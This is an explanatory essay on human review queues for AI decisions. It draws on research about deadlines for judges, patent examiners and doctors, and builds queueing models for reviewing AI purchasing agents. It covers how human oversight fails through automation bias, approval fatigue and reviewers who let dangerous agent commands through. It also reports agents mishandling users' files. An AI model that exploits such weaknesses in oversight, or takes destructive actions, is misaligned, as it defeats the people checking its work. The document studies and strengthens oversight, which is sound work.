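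Federal judges face a milder kind of deadline. Twice a year, on 31 March and 30 September, the US courts publish a list of motions each judge has left pending for more than six months. The judges have life tenure and fixed salaries, so the only penalty is embarrassment. De Figueiredo, Lahav and Siegelman (2020), in *The Six-Month List and the Unintended Consequences of Judicial Accountability*, studied all federal civil cases from 1980 to 2017 and a hand-coded sample of motions for summary judgment, which ask a judge to decide a case without a trial. They used the sample to exploit a quirk in the calendar, which gave a judge about seven months to decide a motion filed on 29 August 2011 before it went on the list, but about thirteen months for one filed two days later.

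The list shortened the average motion's duration by ten to thirty days, and judges closed far more cases in the week before publication, but some motions took longer. Suja Thomas's 2018 review on Jotwell, which describes an earlier draft, reports that when motions missed the March list, judges left about a fifth of them until the last three weeks before the September list. In the draft, cases closed in list weeks were 40% more likely to come back on appeal. The published version describes its evidence of extra errors as only suggestive, and judges choose which cases to close in a list week, so those cases may differ from the rest.

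*Non-Monetary Incentives and Bureaucratic Performance* (Petkun, 2026) avoids most of that problem by using a much larger set of motions. It compares motions filed just before and just after the cut-off dates. These motions should be alike except for how much time judges have. Judges resolved the most exposed motions about 14% faster, but later delays offset part of the gain, and appeals courts reversed those rulings more often. In the main estimates in an appendix to an earlier version, *Social Sanctions & Bureaucratic Performance* (2025), six more months before the list raised the share of rulings upheld on appeal by about three to five percentage points. There was no comparable change at four dummy cut-off dates. In the narrowest comparison, of motions filed within a week of the cut-off, the effect disappears, though that estimate is imprecise.

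The appendix shows no clear change in how often judges granted or denied motions. Law Street Media's *The Two Days of the Year When Most Summary Judgment Orders* also reports similar outcomes before the deadline and at other times. The quality of decisions could still have fallen, because hurried judges can wrongly grant and wrongly deny more motions without changing how often each side wins. A manager who watches only the approval rate would miss the problem.

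Croatia's judges have annual quotas, which court presidents check monthly. In *Deadlines, Judicial Decisions, and Firm Outcomes*, Chen and Nagarathinam studied 4.1 million suits decided from 2010 to 2016. Courts close about twice as many cases on the last day of a month as on an average day. Rulings from the last ten days of a month come sooner after the final hearing, and the losing side is about 9% more likely to appeal (an increase of 0.4 percentage points on a base of 4.3%), though an appeal doesn't prove an error. Profits at defendant firms also fall by roughly a third after a month-end ruling, compared with firms that got theirs earlier. So large an effect is hard to attribute to a few days' haste, which suggests that month-end cases differ in ways the statistical controls miss. This weakens the appeals result somewhat too.

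### A deadline that seems to have saved lives

The clearest evidence in the other direction comes from English emergency departments, which had to admit, discharge or transfer nearly all patients within four hours of arrival. Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye studied the target in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2023), using a *bunching* method that Petkun later adapted for judges. They counted how many patients left in each interval after arrival and found a spike just before four hours. They then fitted a smooth curve to the intervals away from the spike to estimate what the counts would have been without the target. This works only if the target affects nobody far from the four-hour mark, which is a strong assumption.

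The researchers estimated that the target shortened affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes and reduced their mortality by about 14%. It also distorted medical decisions, leading doctors to order more tests and admit more patients to hospital. After comparing different kinds of hospitals and patients, the researchers concluded that the shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, probably saved the lives.

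Two differences likely explain why this deadline did good while the judges' list seems to have reduced accuracy somewhat. First, emergency patients get worse while they wait, unlike most civil motions. Second, a doctor who ran short of time could admit the patient, which allowed more care and more time for diagnosis, while a judge had to rule or appear on the list.

A review queue can give reviewers the same kind of exit, a button that passes a doubtful case upward without counting against them. The company can also limit how long a case waits before review starts, as in the running example, so that the clock isn't running while someone reads. Judges and drug reviewers know their deadlines months ahead and can put off work until then, which nobody can do with a ten-minute limit. But a target for cases finished per shift would bring the month-end rush back. For drugs, the Cato Institute's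 *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, a brief on the work of Cohen and colleagues, proposes a "holding tank", in which regulators look again at some approvals from busy periods before they become final. Chen and Nagarathinam suggest the same for rulings. A company could do this with little extra work by rechecking a few of the orders its reviewers approved in the last minutes of a shift.

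### Two defaults in American law

Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older and disabled people, uses a version of passing upward. Under section 1869 of the Social Security Act, an administrative law judge has 90 days to decide a hospital's or patient's appeal over a payment. If the judge is late, the appellant may take the case to the next level, the Medicare Appeals Council, and if the Council is late too, to a federal court, provided enough money is at stake. A late case stays where it is unless the appellant asks to move it, so the default is to keep waiting.

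The right to escalate was of limited use when the judges fell years behind in the 2010s. The Council also had a backlog, and it could decide on the written file, so an appellant who escalated might not get a hearing. In *American Hospital Association v. Burwell* (2016), the federal appeals court in Washington held that hospitals could sue over the delays despite having this right. People whose cases are in an AI review queue will also reasonably prefer to stay where they are if the next level is full or reviews cases less thoroughly.

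The immigration courts tried a much harsher default in 2026. The Executive Office for Immigration Review's *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026), an interim rule published on 6 February, made full review of appeals discretionary. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EOIR and DOJ issue final rule changing BIA administrative appellate review regulations* (2026), the Board would have had to dismiss every appeal within 15 days of filing unless one member referred it to the whole Board and a majority of the permanent members voted to accept it within 10 days of filing. Most people would also have had 10 days to appeal instead of 30.

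Under the 2026 rule, an appeal would be dismissed if the Board's members did nothing. Dismissal leaves the immigration judge's decision in force, so this is a proceed default. If the judge has ordered a deportation, it can go ahead although nobody on the Board has examined the case. The Justice Department cited the Board's backlog to justify the change and pointed to earlier streamlining, which raised the Board's productivity by 50% in 2001. But those reforms still required a member to review the case. Under the 2002 version, a single member could affirm without writing an opinion, but only after concluding that the result was correct.

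Fourteen former members of the Board objected that dismissal would be nearly inevitable and that the department had used misleading statistics. They also expected the work to reappear elsewhere, because federal courts would receive judges' spoken decisions that no one had filtered or explained and would send many of them back.

A default like this one also hides a shortage of reviewers. In 2025 the department had cut the Board from 28 authorised members to 15. Such a cut would normally lengthen the queue if review were the default, but with dismissal as the default, the queue stays short however few members there are, and only the share of appeals that expire unread rises. An organisation that lets AI decisions stand when reviewers run out of time should therefore report that share as prominently as its backlog. It should also start timing each case when it arrives. According to the rule's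 preamble, the department's inspector general found in 2012 that the immigration courts' office was reporting an average of 54 days for appeals before a single member, when the whole process took 372, because the office had started counting partway through.

The new default never took effect. On 8 March 2026, the day before the rule was due to begin, District Judge Randolph Moss set aside the dismissal provision, the 10-day filing limit and a provision that waived any issue missing from the notice of appeal. Moss found that the department had issued them without following the procedure the law requires. Because the order rested on that fault and not on the plaintiffs' due process claim, it leaves open whether an agency may dismiss unread appeals by default. The judge let the rest of the rule stand, including shorter briefing schedules and limits on extending the Board's deadlines. Five days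 later the immigration courts' director confirmed that the time to appeal was still 30 days. In June, *New BIA Procedural Rules* (Sury, 2026) advised immigration lawyers that the order still blocked several provisions.

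## How the time spent on each case affects errors

The calculations so far use a fixed average review time of five minutes and measure only whether reviews start on time, but the company has some control over how long reviews take. A reviewer who spends longer on an order is more likely to notice that an agent has bought 5,000 monitors instead of 50, but the orders behind it wait longer. With six reviewers, raising the average review time from five minutes to five and a half increases the share of orders started late from 8% to nearly a third.

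### How misses fall with time

Bartolucci and Vivo, whose queueing model also covers rework and waiting, use a simple curve for the chance that an error survives a review lasting $r$ minutes:

$$p(r) = p_\infty + (p_0 - p_\infty)e^{-\kappa r}$$

Here $p_0$ is the chance that an unchecked case is wrong and gets through. The floor, $p_\infty$, covers errors that a reviewer would miss however long they looked, such as forged bank details that match a tampered record. The *verification skill*, $\kappa$, sets how quickly a reviewer finds the rest.

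Suppose that 20% of orders are wrong without review, the floor is 4%, and $\kappa$ is 0.3 per minute. These values are invented, and the 20% is far higher than the 5% assumed earlier. Each minute of review then removes about a quarter of the remaining findable errors. For every hundred orders, reviewers catch about four wrong ones in the first minute spent on each order and about one in the sixth.

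### The best review time for the purchasing team

The late orders matter too. Suppose an order goes through if nobody has opened it after ten minutes, but stays in line, so a reviewer still spends time on it to no effect. If $\ell$ is the share of orders that start late, the share of all orders that are escaped errors is

$$E = (1-\ell)\,p(r) + \ell\,p_0$$

With sixty orders an hour and six reviewers, Erlang C gives $\ell$ for each average review time.

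| Average review | Utilisation | Errors missed in timely reviews | Orders that start late | Escaped errors, all orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 minutes | 42% | 11.6% | almost none | 11.6% |
| 4 minutes | 67% | 8.8% | 0.2% | 8.8% |
| 4.7 minutes | 78% | 7.9% | 3% | 8.3% |
| 5 minutes | 83% | 7.6% | 8% | 8.6% |
| 5.5 minutes | 92% | 7.1% | 31% | 11.1% |

The average review time that lets the fewest errors escape is about 4.7 minutes. When the average is below four minutes, hardly any orders are late, so reviewers can take longer with almost no downside. Raising it from 5 to 5.5 minutes catches another 0.5 wrong orders per hundred reviews finished on time, but makes another 23 orders per hundred late. A company that is unsure of its figures should aim for a shorter average, because reviews that are 0.7 minutes too short add about half a percentage point of escaped errors, while those 0.8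 minutes too long add almost three.

A seventh reviewer would raise the best review time per case to 5.4 minutes and lower escaped errors to 7.5%. Six reviewers can achieve the same error rate if the software removes expired orders from the queue, with a best review time of about 5.6 minutes.

Doubling the verification skill does more than either. With $\kappa$ at 0.6, six reviewers who average 4.4 minutes let through 5.3%, even if expired orders stay in line. It is less clear how to double it, but the way software presents a case probably matters. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. People missed small but important errors when the display listed every step the agent had taken, and a redesigned display cut the time they spent finding errors. That amounts to a higher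 $\kappa$ if they find at least as many errors. How people use the time also matters. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence about the particular change.

The shape of the result is more reliable than the exact numbers. The table treats every order as if it got the average review time. If review times varied as widely as Erlang C assumes and were unrelated to how hard each order was, reviewers averaging five minutes would miss 10.4% instead of 7.6%, because very short reviews would add more misses than long ones would prevent. In practice, reviewers spend longer on harder orders, which should offset some of those extra misses. It also makes $\kappa$ difficult to estimate from logs, since long reviews may show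 more escaped errors than short ones because the cases were harder. To measure the curve, a company would have to deliberately vary the review time on comparable cases whose answers it knows.

### Why a longer line justifies a shorter look

The table gives one average for all orders, but reviewers can tell some orders apart. An order for printer paper from the usual supplier looks safer than one for a crane from a new one. Bartolucci and Vivo let the reviewer glance at a case, estimate the probability $\pi$ that it is wrong, and then decide how long to spend on it. Let $K$ be the loss from an escaped error and $\theta$ the cost of using one more minute of the reviewer's time. Ignoring the floor, the reviewer wants to minimise

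$$\theta r + K\pi e^{-\kappa r}$$

After $r$ minutes, the next minute reduces the expected loss by roughly $\kappa K\pi e^{-\kappa r}$. The reviewer should continue until that gain falls to $\theta$, which gives a review time of

$$r^* = \frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\frac{\kappa K\pi}{\theta}$$

If even the first moment of checking gains less than it costs, the reviewer should pass the case without a check. That happens when $\pi$ is below the *review threshold*,

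$$\pi^* = \frac{\theta}{\kappa K}$$

If reviewers can never find a certain share of errors, $K$ shrinks by that share in both formulas.

In this example, a reviewer works alone, an escaped error costs €500, and each minute of delay costs €2 per waiting order. As before, $\kappa$ is 0.3 and review can't find a fifth of errors, so $\kappa K$ becomes 0.3 × 500 × 0.8, or €120. With three orders waiting, an extra minute of review costs €6, and the threshold is 5%. With twelve waiting, the minute costs €24 and the threshold is 20%. An order with a 40% chance of being wrong should get 6.9 minutes of review when three orders are waiting and 2.3 minutes when twelve are. For an order with a 20% chance, the times are 4.6 minutes and zero.

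A reviewer who passes riskier orders in a busy hour may be doing what the company would want. In Bartolucci and Vivo's formula for a single queue, raising utilisation from 80% to 90% by adding cases makes a minute of review cost nearly six times as much, before reviewers adjust. Their worked example compares two workflows that differ only in how common risky drafts are. With more risky drafts, the reviewer has more to check and the queue gets longer. The threshold for checking a draft rises from an 11% chance of error to 33%, so the reviewer passes drafts with a 30% chance of error unchecked.

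That outcome is optimal only for the capacity the company has chosen to pay for, and the model makes two optimistic assumptions. The first is that the reviewer's initial glance takes no time and gives a sound estimate of $\pi$, but fluent text can make a bad draft look safe. The second is that the reviewer takes the full cost $K$ into account. A reviewer whose manager tracks queue length and who never hears about escaped errors will act as if $K$ were small and check too little, even when the queue is short.

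Under a hard deadline, delaying an order that has eight minutes left does no harm if someone still opens it in time, but delaying one with thirty seconds left may mean it is never reviewed. Where only the deadline matters, $\theta$ depends on both how many orders are waiting and how much time they have left.

Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun (2013), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, reached a similar rule for someone who runs a series of imperfect tests to decide which of two types a customer is. The tester should continue while the probability they assign to one type lies inside an interval, and stop once the evidence is strong enough in either direction. Under certain conditions, the interval narrows as the line grows and as more tests are completed.

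A reviewer should sometimes decide against the test results. Suppose 1% of orders are wrong and a warning sign is five times as common in wrong orders as in correct ones. An order with the sign still has only about a 5% chance of being wrong. If nobody is waiting, the reviewer should investigate. If the line is long and approving a wrong order does ten times as much harm as blocking a correct one, the reviewer should approve the order despite the warning. Alizamir and colleagues found that deciding against the test results is advisable only when there is congestion.

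### How people respond to the line

Laboratory evidence suggests that people adjust too little to the number of cases waiting when they decide how much information to gather. Kremer and de Véricourt (2023), in *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, gave participants a task, designed to match this kind of theory, in which gathering more information improved a diagnosis but let other cases pile up. Participants gathered too little information when few cases were waiting and too much when many were. When the system was crowded, the best choice was sometimes to decide without any test or before a result came back, and participants had trouble doing this. They made more diagnostic errors and caused more congestion than the best policy would have.

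Suppose again that agents send the purchasing team 70 orders an hour in the morning and 50 in the afternoon. With the best average review times, about 4.1 minutes in the morning and 5.4 in the afternoon, 8.4% of the day's orders are escaped errors. If all six reviewers take 4.7 minutes all day, the share is 9.7%. Participants in the experiment responded somewhat to the line, so the increase for a team like them would be smaller than these 1.3 percentage points.

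Bartolucci and Vivo's model describes what a reviewer ought to do, so these results don't contradict it. They do make a busy shift harder to interpret. A manager who sees reviews shorten from five minutes to four and a half as the line grows may suspect carelessness, when four minutes would have been better still. Reviewing too quickly on a quiet afternoon is easier to overlook, because nobody complains about a reviewer who clears the line and then waits. Showing reviewers a suggested time that changes with the length of the line could help with both problems.

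The experiment is closer to an AI review queue than most of the agency evidence is, because it is about the decision to stop looking. However, the participants faced a defined series of tests with known costs, while a reviewer looking at an order often doesn't know what further checking would reveal.

### Patent examiners with less time

The best field evidence comes from the US patent office, which sets by rule how many hours examiners get for each application. The allowance shrinks by roughly 10–15% with each promotion up the federal pay scale. An examiner of artificial intelligence patents gets 45.1 hours at grade GS-7 and 23.4 at GS-14. For compound tools, one of the simplest fields, the allowance falls from 19.7 hours to 10.2.

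Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, used these promotions to study 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 and decided by July 2012. For each of about 9,000 examiners, they compared decisions made at different grades, so an examiner's general leniency cannot explain the result. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners are unlikely to have received better applications.

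As examiners' time allowance fell by about half, their grant rates rose by 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the statistical controls. Examiners also did less of the slow work. Rejections for obviousness, which usually require piecing together several earlier publications, fell by about four points as a share of the total. The share of cited earlier work that examiners had found themselves, a rough measure of searching, also fell by four points. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had the hours given to a GS-7 examiner, the office's grant rate would be about 14 points lower, reducing the number of patents it grants by a fifth.

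The last two promotions also let examiners sign off on more of their work without a supervisor, so they might grant more because nobody is checking. Frakes and Wasserman answer that grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, which formally changed only pay and the hours allowed per case. But in the version of their analysis that controls for years of experience, those earlier promotions account for 5.0 points of the 10.8-point total increase, and the last two account for the rest. Their stronger argument is that the grant rate jumped after each promotion and later drifted down. By their ninth year at GS-14, examiners' grant rate was about seven points lower than when they reached that grade. This pattern fits examiners learning to work within a smaller time allowance better than it fits them slacking off once unsupervised.

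The study also does not establish that the extra patents were invalid, because no court ruled on most of them. Owners later renewed a smaller share of these patents, which suggests they were worth less.

The direction of the change matters most for an AI review queue. US law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who can't state a reason to refuse must grant it. Examiners with less time found fewer reasons to refuse. Many approval screens for AI agents also favor approval, because approving takes one click while refusing means explaining what the agent should do instead. A company could reduce this bias by asking for a short reason in both cases, although this would use up some of the time it is trying to protect. The size of the effect doesn't transfer, because an examiner spends 19 hours on an average application, and halving that is very different from halving a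 five-minute check.

Freeman, Robinson and Scholtes (2020), in *Gatekeeping under Congestion*, studied more than 350,000 visits to one emergency department, where physicians had to decide whether to admit each patient or send them home. Physicians got this decision wrong more often when the department was congested. Congestion also brings noise, interruptions and bed shortages, so less time per patient may explain only part of the increase.

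### Relying on the AI when time is short

Unlike patent examiners and emergency physicians, who form their own view of a case, a reviewer in an AI queue starts with the system's answer, and adopting it is the quickest way to finish. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of this bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, but says the size of the effect appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

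Reviewers' bias toward an AI's suggestions can be severe even without a deadline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 80% to 20%. Among very experienced readers it fell from 82% to 46%. The suggestions were simulated, and a hospital probably wouldn't tolerate 12 errors in 40, so the experiment measures how people react to bad advice, not how often they would get it.

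In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. The AI improved the experts' performance overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing the AI's estimate.

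The time limit made the final answers after these switches less accurate, but it did not make the switches more frequent. The experts also relied on the AI more under time pressure, and the difference was statistically significant, though they still gave slightly more weight to their own first estimates than to its advice. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. This was a small study of one task, and Rosbach and colleagues note that one earlier experiment found more reliance on automation under time limits while another found less.

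If time pressure does increase reliance on the AI, a long queue harms review in two ways. Reviewers have less time for each case, and they catch fewer errors per minute because they start by assuming the AI is right. The purchasing example holds $\kappa$ constant, so it would understate the damage from overload.

AI support can itself also shorten reviews. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, a study with an unusually high share of cancer cases, radiologists averaged 13 seconds per examination with AI support and 21 without. With AI, they detected 7% fewer of the cancers but were 28% better at clearing healthy women. The study can't separate the effects of shorter reviews and the AI's advice. An earlier study found that radiologists took longer with AI, 72 seconds instead of 63. A team planning its queue should therefore time its reviewers while they can see the AI's answer, and count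 both missed cases and false alarms.

### Approval rates for AI agents

Coding agents ask their users for permission many times a day. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and described approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

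The approval rate alone doesn't show whether users are careless. Suppose 3% of the agent's requests are dangerous. A perfect user rejects exactly those and approves 97%. A user who rejects a random 3% also approves 97%, but lets through nearly all of the dangerous requests. Telling these users apart requires knowing which requests were dangerous.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that decline may be a selection effect, since people who get through many prompts may be quick approvers from the start. If fatigue is the cause, that is a reason to send people fewer requests.

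This is much better evidence of weak review than the 97%, but it probably exaggerates the problem. The testers worked in a test environment where they had nothing to lose if a file was deleted, and a developer with a real database has more reason to read carefully. Anthropic was also making the case for replacing most prompts with its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, real users would have to be several times as attentive as the testers to catch most dangerous commands.

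Users can be selective. In the same company's data, they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. A plan is easier to judge, and a user may reject a safe one because they want something else, so the two rates measure different things. But users who reject that many plans are clearly reading some of what the agent shows them.

The prompts may cause some of the errors. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let actions through automatically. In 31, the prompt displayed a command without its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the prompt doesn't show what the script will delete. More time would not help much unless the user opened the script, so the miss curve for such a prompt has a high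 floor.

Experienced users may also check at a different stage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that they let more actions through automatically but interrupt the agent more often. Judged by approval rate alone, they would look worse than beginners even if they caught more errors.

Changes over time are nearly as hard to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects, using 11,429 reviews over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30% in the first half of each person's reviews to 37% in the second. From the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest, it rose from 28% to 42%, while comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects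 fell, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers commented less as they approved more. But reviewers would also comment less if the code had improved. All four agents in the comparison received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure code quality directly and can't rule out that it improved. The typical wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which suggests a growing workload but doesn't show how long reviewers spent reading.

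Measuring active reading time would help to separate these explanations. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for review times that don't rise as the agent's work becomes more complex. It also suggests tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. Shorter reviews alone could come from practice, a better display or a sensible response to a long queue. An innocent explanation is harder to find when a reviewer spends ten seconds on both a €200 order for paper and a €200,000 order for machinery.

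## Which AI decisions to send to a human

The purchasing company has so far held every large order for approval, which gives its reviewers 60 orders an hour, but size is a crude guide to risk. Suppose the agents file 300 orders an hour in total, and software estimates each order's chance of being wrong. The estimates average 5%, and a fifth of them are above 8%. If the company instead holds every order above 8%, reviewers still get 60 an hour. If the estimates are accurate, those 60 include about half of the 15 wrong orders that arrive each hour. The 60 large orders would include only three if size had nothing to do with risk.

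### A threshold that moves with the line

A fixed threshold of an 8% chance of error suits only one level of staffing. When two of the six reviewers go to lunch, the other four can finish 48 orders an hour, but the software keeps sending 60. When eight are on duty, they are idle more than a third of the time, while orders with a 7% chance of error go through without review.

The company could instead raise the threshold as the line grows. For example, the software could hold orders above 6% when the line is empty, and raise the threshold by one percentage point for each waiting order. The table compares the two rules under the assumptions of Erlang C, with expired orders staying in line.

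| Reviewers | Threshold | Orders sent per hour | Orders that start late | Wrong orders opened in time, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Fixed | 60 | nearly all, eventually | almost none, eventually |
| 4 | Moving | 47 | 8% | 5.7 |
| 6 | Fixed | 60 | 8% | 7.0 |
| 6 | Moving | 67 | 0.2% | 8.0 |
| 8 | Fixed | 60 | 0.04% | 7.6 |
| 8 | Moving | 81 | almost none | 9.1 |

Staff don't have to tell the software when a reviewer is at lunch, because the length of the queue already reflects it. With six reviewers, the moving threshold sends more orders to review but makes fewer of them late, because it sends most of them when the queue is short.

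The moving threshold has less of an advantage if the software removes expired orders. Four reviewers with a fixed threshold then open about 6.0 wrong orders an hour in time, slightly more than with the moving threshold and no removal. A company that already removes expired orders therefore gains most from a moving threshold when it has reviewers to spare. The moving threshold also keeps four reviewers busy 99% of the time, so their breaks have to be scheduled.

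How fast should the threshold rise? Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, derive the best rule for a model in which waiting has a cost. The software should send a case with risk score $s$ to a person if

$$c_{\text{auto}}(s) \ge c_h + V(q+1) - V(q)$$

The left side is the expected cost of letting the AI's decision stand. On the right, $c_h$ is the cost of the reviewer's labour, and $V(q)$ is the expected future cost when $q$ cases are waiting or under review. The difference $V(q+1)-V(q)$ is the expected cost of the delay that one more case causes for other cases. This difference grows as the queue gets longer, so the threshold for sending a case to a human rises too.

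Reviewers may make the same adjustment themselves. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, they let riskier cases through unchecked when the queue is long. If both the software and the reviewers adjust for the harm of delay, they count it twice.

### Classify, admit, schedule, learn

Social media platforms face an extreme version of this problem. In 2023 Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month, or four million per reviewer. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) models a platform whose software makes three decisions about posts and learns from the reviewers' answers.

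The software first classifies each post on arrival. It uses only the post's type, meaning features such as its format and wording, and keeps the post if posts of that type do no net harm on average. This decision takes effect immediately and stands until a reviewer reverses it, so it also applies if time runs out before anyone reviews the post.

Next, the software decides whether to admit the post to the review queue. It does so if

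$$\beta\, r_k\, \ell_k \ge Q_k$$

Here $r_k$ is the average loss per period if the software makes the better automatic choice for type $k$ and nobody checks it. A post's lifetime, $\ell_k$, is the number of periods in which people will see it, and $Q_k$ is the number of posts of that type already waiting. The constant $\beta$ sets how much harm justifies a longer queue.

This rule can send quite different posts to review than a threshold on average harm would. Suppose nearly all posts of one type are very slightly beneficial. They look borderline, but reviewing them gains almost nothing. Suppose that in another type, nine posts in ten do 2.2 units of good and the tenth does 10 units of harm. These posts are clearly beneficial on average, so a threshold meant to catch borderline types would skip them, even though each review would prevent an average of one unit of harm.

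When a reviewer becomes free, the software assigns them a post, favoring types with many posts waiting and short review times. The reviewer's verdict corrects the decision and gives the software a label to learn from about that type. Labels arrive late when the queue is long, so admitting too many posts also slows learning.

The model has three kinds of loss. *Classification loss* arises when the software has too few labels to determine which choice is better for a type. *Idiosyncrasy loss* comes from differences within a type, which make some unreviewed decisions wrong even when the averages are known. *Delay loss* is the harm a wrong decision does while the post waits for review. Admitting more posts to the review queue reduces idiosyncrasy loss and increases delay loss.

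Lykouris and Weng compare their rule with an idealised benchmark that has the same number of reviewers but no delay for the posts it admits. In one example, a post arrives every period and the reviewer can finish half of them. If no posts go to review, the loss is twice the benchmark's. The loss is still at least a third higher than the benchmark's when every post goes to review, because the line grows until the reviewer reaches posts after people have stopped looking at them.

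The admission rule's main guarantee is that if posts stay visible a hundred times longer, the upper limit on this extra loss grows only tenfold. If the system sends everything or nothing to review, the extra loss can grow a hundredfold. No deterministic rule can guarantee slower growth than the admission rule in general. The version that learns from labels guarantees the same limit plus a term that shrinks as the system runs longer. A fixed threshold has no such guarantee, because in the worst case every arriving post falls just outside the range it sends to review.

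In a simulation where the number of reviewers alternated between nine and two, the rule stayed close to the benchmark and did much better than a policy that adjusted to each period's expected arrivals and staffing but ignored the actual queue. This supports using the length of the queue as well as the work schedule.

In the model, reviewers are never wrong and the harm from delay builds gradually. The second assumption fits a harmful post, which spreads while it waits, but not a held purchase order, which does no harm until its deadline. The purchasing team can still use the admission logic, but the guarantee doesn't apply to its queue.

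### When the AI becomes less reliable

If a supplier changes the format of its price list, the agents may start misreading it, and an order that scores 8% may really have a 16% chance of being wrong. Wang and Rachev call this *reliability drift*. It is a reason to lower the threshold and review more orders, but the extra reviews lengthen the queue, which is a reason to raise the threshold.

In their simulation, letting the AI decide a case with score $s$ costs $50s^2$ in normal conditions and $100s^2$ during drift, and a review costs 2 in labour. With no delay cost, the threshold for review is a score of 0.20 normally and 0.14 during drift. If each extra case also adds a delay cost of 6, a review costs 8 in total, and the thresholds rise to 0.40 and 0.28. If drift raises the delay cost from 6 to 14, the threshold stays at 0.40 during drift. If drift raises the delay cost above 14, the software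 should send fewer cases during drift than in normal conditions. With these costs, drift lowers the threshold only if the total cost of a review less than doubles.

To prove that the threshold falls during drift, Wang and Rachev assume that the direct increase in risk outweighs the increase in delay costs, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. The thresholds did fall in their simulation, so the result is plausible for settings like theirs, where errors are costly.

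In the simulation, ten tasks arrived each minute and five reviewers each finished 1.2 a minute. The best policy, which responded to both the queue and the drift, had a 55% lower cost than a fixed threshold. That figure overstates the advantage of a moving threshold, because the fixed one left the reviewers nearly idle and a lower one would probably have done much better. Wang and Rachev fault the fixed threshold partly for long queues, but its queue averaged only 0.22 tasks, against about six for the other policies.

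A third policy, which adjusted to the queue but ignored drift, makes a fairer comparison. Its total cost was 27.0, against 26.1 for the best policy, and its rate of severe errors was 4.7%, against 2.5%. Detecting drift therefore reduced total cost only slightly but prevented nearly half of the severe errors.

Adjusting the threshold can't make up for a serious shortage of reviewers. Suppose the company requires a person to check every order above some level of risk, which means 50 orders an hour normally and 120 during drift, and the AI is drifting a fifth of the time. Six reviewers can finish 72 orders an hour, more than the average of 64, so by Wang and Rachev's capacity theorem the queue doesn't grow without limit. But during drift it grows by 48 orders an hour. A five-minute episode, the average in their simulation, adds four orders, which is harmless. An eight-hour episode adds 384,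 but six reviewers can start only about twelve in ten minutes. For drift that lasts hours, the company needs a way to pause its agents.

### An AI judge before the reviewers

A company can also have a second AI system check the first one's work before a person sees it. In *When to Screen, When to Bypass*, Lin and Zhang (2026) model this second system as a *judge*, a language model that sends work it classifies as faulty back to the first AI and passes the rest to people. Work that a person rejects also goes back to be redone.

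In their main example, 30% of the AI's outputs are wrong. The judge rejects 10% of the correct ones and lets through 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 outputs, it passes 69 to people, and 63 of those are correct. A hundred human reviews therefore yield 91 approved outputs with the judge and 70 without it. But the judge also adds *rework* because it sends back some correct outputs. To get 100 approved outputs, the AI has to produce 159 with the judge and 143 without it.

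Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on which resource is scarce. For example, an AI might produce 100 outputs an hour, with a judge that can check 90 and reviewers who can each check ten.

| Reviewers | Best use of the judge |
|---|---|
| Up to 6.2 | Check everything |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | Run the judge at full capacity and send the rest directly to people |
| 7.2 to 10 | Check less and less, although the judge has time to spare |
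| 10 or more | Skip the judge |

With six reviewers, the judge raises the number of approved outputs from 42 to 55 an hour. With nine, the workflow approves 63 an hour without the judge, 64 if the judge checks as much as it can, and 68 if it checks about a third. With that many reviewers, the AI is the bottleneck, and each good output that the judge rejects takes up time the AI could have used for new work. If the company can easily run more copies of the AI, this problem disappears, and the judge should check as much as it can. Companies can probably do this in most cases, since copies of a model are easier to add than trained reviewers.

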